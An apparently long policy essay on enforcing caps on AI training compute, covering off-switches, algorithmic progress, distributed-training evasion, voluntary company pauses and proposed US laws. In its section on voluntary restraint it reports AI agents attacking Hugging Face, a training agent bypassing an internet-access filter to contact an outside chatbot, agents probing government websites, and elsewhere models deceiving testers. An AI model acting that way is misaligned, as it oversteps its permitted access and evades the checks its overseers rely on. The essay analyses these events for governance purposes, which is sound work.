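More thorough checks expose more private information. A hospital group that trained a large model on its patients' records would have to show those records to foreign inspectors if the training run exceeded 10^22 FLOP, unless the technical body had granted an exception for medical technology. Shavit's method and trusted execution environments would reduce what inspectors see, but they are less mature than ordinary inspection, so companies and patients would lose the most privacy in the early years.

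### The risks of a central off-switch

Technology that remotely disables chips to stop an illegal training run could also disable the chips that a country's hospitals, banks and software companies rely on. A government that controlled it could threaten to use it in a trade dispute, and an attacker could use it by stealing the signing keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers remote disablement technically possible after more research, but politically speculative, because many states would refuse to give others that much power over them. The IAEA, by comparison, works with the consent of its member states and can't switch off a nuclear reactor remotely.

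Licences that expire carry a similar danger, even though nobody has to send a shutdown command. If a war or a cyberattack stopped the licensing authority from issuing new codes, chips everywhere would gradually stop working. Longer licences would allow more time to repair the system, but also more time for violations. With 30-day licences, a site with 10,000 H100s could do ten times as much computation as the treaty allows before it needed a new one. To keep the site below the cap, licences would have to expire within three days. A three-day failure of the authority would then shut down much of the world's AI.

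Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing control among several governments, which makes the voting rule important. If every government had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing, but requiring unanimous agreement for a shutdown would let any government block a shutdown of its own chips.

The treaty works in the second way. It allows for a remote off-switch controlled by its Executive Council. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members and would decide by consensus when to use the switch. Either of them could therefore stop the council from disabling its chips, even if it were breaking the treaty. The switch would mainly work against other countries, which would have no vote on the council unless it admitted them.

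### Concentration of power

Those other countries have good reason to object. Most of them don't design or make advanced chips, yet the treaty would require them to accept inspectors and ask permission to move their own hardware. Leading companies could also persuade regulators to set chip rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet. An oppressive government could use a chip register to find and shut down researchers or organisations it disliked.

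Supporters have partial answers to these objections. The limit of 16 H100s would exempt most universities' small clusters and nearly all individuals. Engineers could publish the security processors' designs so that every country could check them for hidden functions. Countries that joined the treaty could also buy and use chips that it would deny to non-members. This access is a benefit of membership, but also a form of pressure, because the countries that control the chip supply would decide the terms.

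Governments could avoid the most dangerous concentration of power by using inspectors, registers and slower cables instead of a remote off-switch. They would have to send someone to cut the electricity when a site broke the rules, which takes longer and needs the host country's cooperation. That delay could be too long at the largest sites if the cap were as low as 10^24 FLOP, but a cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave months to act.

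## Keeping a limit effective as methods improve

A law that caps training at 10^24 FLOP would allow stronger models each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. This improvement, known as algorithmic progress, comes from better network designs, training methods and data. Developers can also get around a cap by using distillation to copy a stronger model's abilities into a smaller one, or by dividing a training run among sites too small for inspectors to notice.

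### How fast the computation needed is falling

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

The best-known estimate covers only pre-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of nearly three each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a factor of about 6.3 to 1.8 each year.

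*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast methods improve from finished models, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Separating better methods from larger training runs requires knowing how much extra computation helps when the methods stay the same. The paper could measure this for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Its central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but results from the three families differ so much that the range runs from 1 to 50 times.

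The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the 10^24 cap. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several scores on a set of benchmarks, it tracks how much the smallest training run that reached the score shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

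The method is sensitive to unusual models, and for one score it gave a 30,000-fold decline per year. Newer models may also do better because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they reason for longer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a best guess of a 20-fold decline per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic in the discussion of that work called the method unreliable, but his own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold decline.

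Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and estimates that better methods make training about ten times more efficient each year, with a range from 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower estimate of 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the model size stay the same.

If the computation needed for some capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until the capability fits under a cap is

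years = log(computation needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(*r*).

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. It also shows when that capability would need only 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins under the treaty by Scher and colleagues. A single H100 could perform 10^22 FLOP in about ten months.

| What the estimate measures | Fall per year | Years to reach 10^24 FLOP | Years to reach 10^22 FLOP |
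|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Finished models, central estimate | 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Catch-up, median | 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The catch-up rates apply most directly when somebody has already built the dangerous model, because others can then follow its example and may be able to train on its outputs. A lower rate is probably more suitable for a capability that nobody has reached, such as superintelligence.

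### Whether a cap would slow the progress

All these estimates come from years when training runs were growing. A cap would stop that growth, and some methods help large models much more than small ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper estimates that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolated for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from two that helped more as models grew. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent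 Algorithms*, the improvement would have been far smaller without that growth.

However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a long-term limit might lead researchers to develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

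Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much computation researchers need to discover better methods. He catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each one, he added up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

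Many of the improvements took little computation to discover. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips for testing. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model across chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, for example.

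Barnett then checked which discoveries would still have been possible under a cap. About half would have been possible if each developer had been limited to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, and about half if each had been limited to eight H100s. The treaty lets people keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

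His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, post-training and the unpublished work of closed companies, so the research used more computation than they show. But researchers with less computation would have used it more carefully. The study counts every improvement equally, so the half that a cap would have prevented could have mattered much more or much less than the other half. The computation used for new discoveries has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median discovery in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, excluding discoveries that need almost no computation, and a cap near that level might then slow research.

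Together, the two studies suggest that a cap would do little to stop researchers from finding new methods but would keep them from getting the full benefit of some of those methods. The rates in the table are therefore probably too high for a cap that has been in force for years, though they may be about right for the first year or two, while developers are still applying what they already know.

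### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can save a great deal of computation in one step. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute. The same saving would bring a model that originally took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train just under a cap of 10^24.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to today's models, because developers often don't disclose it. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled from their main estimate, but found similar rates of progress when they included them. This suggests that distillation isn't the main source of progress, though they may have missed some distilled models.

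The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly when developers use every method available. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the computation to train and did better on the tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from other improvements.

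When a smaller model is trained on text from a larger one, a law could count the larger model's computation towards the smaller model's total, as Aguirre's definition does. Inspectors would then have to find out where the training text came from, which is hard when AI systems write so much of the text online. Many of the larger models are also free to download.

But distillation mainly passes on abilities that a larger model already has. If a cap stopped anyone from training stronger models, distillation would bring small models closer to the best existing ones and then contribute much less.

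### Training across many small sites

Developers can also hide a large run by dividing it among separate sites. A family of methods called DiLoCo makes this possible without the fast connections that ordinary training needs. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then compresses its changes and sends them to be averaged with those from the other sites.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that used these methods to evade the treaty. Each site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s, so nobody had to register it, and the sites communicated over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. The developer had up to two years.

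| Computation | Sites | Cost of hardware | Computation for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A developer would need only two sites to exceed the treaty's cap. Much larger runs are less attractive because small sites don't have enough memory for a large model. The developer would have to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient, which would waste most of the extra computation.

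The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, so the figures for thousands of sites are uncertain. But developers have already trained one sizeable model, Covenant-72B, this way. They compressed the changes 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

Distributed training becomes a more serious problem as methods improve. Today, using hidden sites to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP in a data centre would cost more than $3.8 billion. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, the same capability would need only 10^24 FLOP after two years, and two sites with $1.6 million of hardware would be enough.

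Rahman proposes that owners also register clusters with a lot of memory, even if the chips are slow. The treaty's limit on computing power would allow a site with 50 older A100 chips, which together have about three times as much memory as 16 H100s. A memory limit would force anyone evading the computing limit to train smaller models or link more sites.

### The risk of losing the option

Governments that see no need for a cap today may want one later, but Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that by then they may be unable to enforce it. He assumes that they would use a system like the treaty's, and that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous, so people could keep using them. He defines a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or do either after modification.

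Governments could lose the option of restricting AI in several ways. Chips could spread too widely to track, better methods could make the cap useless, somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or society could become too dependent on AI to accept restrictions. Barnett rates such developments by how hard they would be to undo. A government could recover from companies' political influence or from a failure of monitoring. Regaining control of widely scattered chips would be difficult, and discoveries that reduce the computation AI needs would be almost impossible to reverse.

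He also thinks that creating a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo, even if its developer never releases it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte, and no one knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters to make sure nobody was running the model.

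Barnett gives no date for when the window will close and says there are no clear points of no return, but the erosion table allows a rough estimate. If a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train turned out to be dangerous, then in about two to eight years anyone with a single H100 might be able to train a model with that capability, assuming the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A different starting point would give a different range, and nobody knows which starting point is right.

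He recommends acting early because a clear warning may come too late. That reasoning would apply in any year, so it can't by itself justify an expensive halt. It does support cheap measures that are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, and he mostly proposes measures of this kind. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated, require companies to report their models' capabilities and develop ways to monitor data centres.

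### Lowering the cap

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the law could divide the cap by three each year. But nobody knows the true rate. If the computation needed fell by a factor of ten each year, the law would still allow capability to grow as much as if methods stayed the same and the cap more than tripled each year.

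Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on broad tests with less computation than the previous record. The panel would rely on evidence instead of a forecast, but it would react only after someone had built the more efficient model, and it wouldn't see models that developers kept secret.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without a full vote in Parliament, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for updating it automatically. That paper also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. As training runs grow, a fixed reporting threshold covers more models, so regulators may want to raise it to avoid burdening developers whose models are no longer near the frontier. A cap meant to keep a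 capability out of reach has to be lowered as methods improve, because developers can then reach that capability with less compute.

Lowering a cap also makes it harder to enforce. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold each year would reach 10^22 after about four years. One site with 16 H100s could exceed that limit in 18 days, and the law would start to affect small companies and university groups. A falling cap can therefore gain a few years, but not the decades that Scher and colleagues want to prepare for.

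Combining the cap with capability tests would make the cap less dependent on a guess about how quickly methods will improve. If regulators tested every model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, they could see how capable developers were making models with the permitted computation, and stop those that scored too high. They would still miss models trained with less computation than that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that the treaty would also keep the limit effective for longer by allowing monitored runs to use only approved algorithms that existed before the agreement. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the institute is also betting that illegally developed methods won't make that much computation enough to build a superintelligence.

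### Restrictions on research

Governments would have to restrict research to stop better methods from appearing. Scher and colleagues would ban work that contributes to more capable general-purpose models or could undermine the treaty's inspections, such as research on distributed training. They want to keep the ban narrow enough for safe, specialised AI to continue, though they might extend it to new approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months.

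A ban on research into more efficient training methods would affect many people besides the companies that build frontier models. Suppose a university researcher finds a way to train a model for reading X-rays with half the computation. If the method also works for language models, a strict rule would forbid her to publish it, and perhaps even to look for it, while a looser rule would let her discovery weaken the cap. She might not know whether it works for language models until she had tested it. Safety researchers might also be barred from sharing results that happened to make models more efficient.

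Supporters can reply that societies already restrict some dangerous research, and that only a small group does this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them regularly about their work, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme would struggle to hide their disappearance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, but it leaves open which research the ban should cover.

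Restrictions on research into better methods would be harder to enforce than a cap on large training runs. An idea can be sent in an email, and many past discoveries needed no more than a few chips. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse to show inspectors their classified programmes. A ban could still slow progress even if some violations went undetected, because it would end open publication and break up the large teams that now work on better methods. It would slow progress much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

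### What happens when the cap is lifted

The longer a cap lasts, the more chips companies can collect for the day it ends. If the world's supply of AI chips kept doubling every six months, it would be about 1,000 times as large after five years.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly a rival could secretly catch up with the leader during a pause, assuming that quadrupling the computation used for research doubles the speed of research. A rival six months behind would need 12 months of secret work if it began at the start of the pause. If it began two years later, it would need less than six months, because it would have more chips.

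The same equations show how fast development would be after a pause. Without a pause, Gan's model takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, following the AI Futures Project's example. If everyone paused for two years at the start of that period and then resumed at full speed, the same progress would take about six and a half months once work resumed. After a five-year pause, it would take about one month. These figures assume companies would keep buying chips at the old rate, which is doubtful if they can't use the chips to train better models.

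Faster development after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan assumes that each year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Two years would reduce it by about 87%, a large benefit even if capability then rose quickly. But during the pause, researchers would be working with the models that existed before it. If the important safety problems appear only in more capable models, much of that work may not help, and faster development would leave less time to solve the new problems.

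Methods can accumulate too. If some work much better in large models, researchers might discover them during the pause but see little benefit until large training runs resumed. This dependence on scale would keep a cap effective for longer, but it would also make the jump in capabilities bigger when governments lifted the cap.

If governments raised the cap in stages, the first step, for example from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, would be especially informative because testers could compare a new model with an older one that had used the same amount of computation and see how much methods had improved. The largest data centres could finish a run of that size within days, so governments would have to require enough time between steps for the tests.

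## Making limits binding on companies and states

How long a limit lasts depends on whether developers and governments keep to it when they would benefit from breaking it. Inspectors can show that someone has broken a limit, but proof alone gives nobody a reason to obey.

### Why each developer gains by exceeding a shared limit

Suppose two companies have agreed on a limit. The table shows both companies' scores for each outcome, with company A's first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

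| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A exceeds the limit | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer a shared limit, which gives them 3 points each, to a race, which gives them 2 each. But A gains a point by exceeding the limit, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the limit, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both exceed the limit and end up with 2 points each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

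A penalty can change the result. If inspectors catch a violation with probability *d* and the penalty costs *F* points, a company does better to keep the limit when

*d* × *F* > 1.

If inspectors catch every violation, any penalty above 1 point is enough. If they catch one in five, the penalty must be more than 5 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap between the best and worst outcomes in the table.

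Companies can't fine each other, but they can end the agreement when one of them cheats. The company that cheated then gains a point at first and loses a point in every later round, so cheating may not be worthwhile. The threat doesn't deter cheating if a single violation gives a lead that nobody else can close, and many people fear that recursive self-improvement would give such a lead.

The scores may be wrong for a developer that fears the race. If A thought that exceeding the limit while B kept to it could cause a catastrophe, it might rate that outcome at 2.5 instead of 4, and it would then keep to the limit as long as it was sure that B did. Some company heads describe their position this way. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center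 Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Reliable checks might be enough to keep developers like these within the limit. But one important company with the original scores could restart the race, and preventing that would take penalties.

### The record of voluntary restraint

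In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 3 it began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

The second pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it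 was confident in its new safeguards.

The pauses show that a leading company will accept delays after its own systems have caused trouble. But OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it could end, and outsiders had to rely on its account of both.

Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. The delay didn't follow an incident. Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100, Diario TI reported.

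The delay doesn't cover post-training or the use of existing models. Earlier in November, Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian-language *Страх от загуба на контрол*. By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused further general releases until it could detect misuse better. Evaluators inside the company could confirm from its records that pre-training hadn't started, but they couldn't make Anthropic wait longer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and it says the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

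Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. A new version in February 2026 removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This means Anthropic was no longer willing to accept the 1-point outcome in the table.

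According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders' office has collected similar statements from other AI companies and complained in early September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to act on them. OpenAI's August pause is a partial counterexample.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended commitments that companies keep rewriting by comparing them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. He argued that a thorough understanding of AI's risks could take decades, and that detailed rules written before then might be badly designed. This is a good reason to let companies revise their tests and safeguards. It is a weaker defence of Anthropic's change, which concerned what the company would do if competitors kept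 going, because better research on risk can't settle that question.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it if an auditor finds that a company's controls are poor. It stopped no training run and sets no limit on capability for auditors to check.

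Voluntary measures sometimes spread from one company to another. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that competitors copy this too. The practices most likely to spread this way are those that hurt a company much less than losing good engineers would, and a long pause would hurt it far more.

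Companies may not be free to agree on a slowdown, because competition law restricts deals in which rivals hold back their products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

### Amodei's principles for a federal law

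Amodei now says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refused to take part could endanger the public. The law he outlined on November 30 would make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, but it would apply only to frontier companies.

According to Diario TI, those companies would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally. Internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. The law would also require a waiting period before a new model could help build its successors.

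Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. OpenAI promised the same after Amodei's first essay. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this did not commit him to any policy. Mowshowitz says the access companies have given so far falls short of an employee's, because they also want to protect their commercial secrets.

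Even an evaluator who could read everything would only make violations easier to find. Bank supervisors are effective because a regulator can act on what they report. Embedded evaluators would need the same backing, so this part of Amodei's plan depends heavily on the power to block.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, so that states could be stricter. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the law. For example, if a company passed every required test but ignored its own engineers' warnings about a fault, people harmed by the fault could still sue. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and also that lawsuits aren't enough on their own, because a company that caused a large enough catastrophe could never pay for the damage.

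### What Congress could pass

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but Trump remains president for two more years and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In June he set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as voluntary. A binding limit would therefore need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Congress might get his signature by attaching a limit to a bill he wants, such as the annual defence bill.

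The election result is also weak evidence that voters want a limit. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that voters passed about 33 restrictive measures, out of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres. But the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

Some of the bills before Congress would do little to restrain developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but companies could ignore them, as Common Dreams noted. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules, according to the text on congress.wiki. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, comes closer to the system that Amodei describes. It would give the Commerce Department's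 Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and define a role for independent verification organisations, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

### The bill to outlaw superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.

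Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in their bill before introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, covered systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that existing models already met that definition. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems whose AI "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is narrower, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how to compare a model with people.

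The bill would also ban some abilities that might lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Deception is a broad category, and current models have already deceived their testers in experiments. A strict reading of the ban could therefore outlaw many of today's most advanced models, whether or not they are superintelligent.

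The pause is easier to apply because it uses a numerical threshold. According to The Standard, it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already available. ChatGPT could stay online, but a hospital could not fine-tune a downloaded model above the threshold on its own records. Read literally, the rule would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault.

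After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or shut down.

People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property, or have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties make *F* in the earlier formula so large that even a small chance of detection should deter most companies. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company that banks and hospitals depend on, and companies would know this, so the threat might deter them less.

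The bill has some support inside the industry. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. Both versions were still in committee after the election, and the sponsors must reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to make them a priority from the first day.

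### The European Commission's power over the market

The European Union already has a more modest binding power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with those rules, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

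For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion. That is about 2% of what Anthropic raised when it went public, so a company that expected a decisive lead might pay it rather than comply. Losing European customers would probably hurt it more.

The Commission has power over a model mainly when it is sold. The Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. OpenAI's internal research model could therefore have attacked Hugging Face without ever being subject to a recall. A developer could also keep its best model out of Europe and use it at home to build the next one. Amodei's law could block that model before training, and the Casar–Sanders bill could ban it, but neither is in force.

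### What a US–China agreement would need

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was, however, using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Three days later, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, his government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the China–US AI dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

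An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. China has presented itself as a supporter of international rules and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but that is a forum for cooperation and doesn't set limits either.

To set a limit, the two countries would first have to agree on something both can measure. A cap on training compute is the most likely candidate, because inspectors can count chips. Both governments would also have to accept foreign inspectors. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

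No court could fine either country for a breach, so each would rely on its ability to resume development if the other cheated. This works only if the cheating is discovered in time. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead when both countries stop. If China secretly continues at full speed and inspectors find out after three months, the United States is still six months ahead when it resumes. If the United States cheats for three months instead, China is a year behind when it finds out. Slow inspections are therefore more dangerous for the country that is behind. China would also have to agree to stay behind for as long as the limit lasted, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to advanced chips, which the United States is trying to restrict.

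A limit in one country can still do some good. Most frontier companies are American, so a US law would slow development of the models closest to dangerous levels. Amodei thinks slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" to improve alignment. But the benefit lasts only until developers elsewhere reach the same level. A permanent ban on superintelligence in one country would eventually fail if others kept developing it, which is why the Casar–Sanders bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

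### Whether a limit would hand the lead to China

Opponents of a limit argue that the most capable AI will bring enormous military and economic power. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Opponents also argue that a limit would bind only the developers that Americans can influence. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, the same dangerous systems would still appear, but under an authoritarian government that may be less careful with them. Casar says that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home for this reason unless other countries agree to one.

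The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, Anthropic's six-week delay would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, even if every American developer had joined it. The United States could keep its lead through a delay of that length but not through a five-year pause. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially if China had to push the frontier forward by itself.

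Chip controls could lengthen the time a rival needs to catch up. Amodei supports three bills on the subject: the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The last is a bipartisan bill on exports of advanced chips, which was in a Senate committee in April 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). He would also limit China's remote access to data centres abroad, since a company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. But chip controls also encourage China to develop its own chips, so they may become less effective after several years.

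Developing AI quickly gives the United States less of an advantage than it seems to, because others can copy American models. Chinese developers can train on the models' outputs, and thieves who stole a model's weights would get all of its abilities at once. Slower development would leave less to copy, and time spent on security could protect the models the United States already has. Suppose the American lead is nine months, or 39 weeks, and a theft would erase it. A six-week delay would then, on average, save more of the lead than it gave up if it made a theft at least 16 percentage points less likely. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's delay will do that, but it isn't obvious that Amodei's plan to delay in order to improve security would help China.

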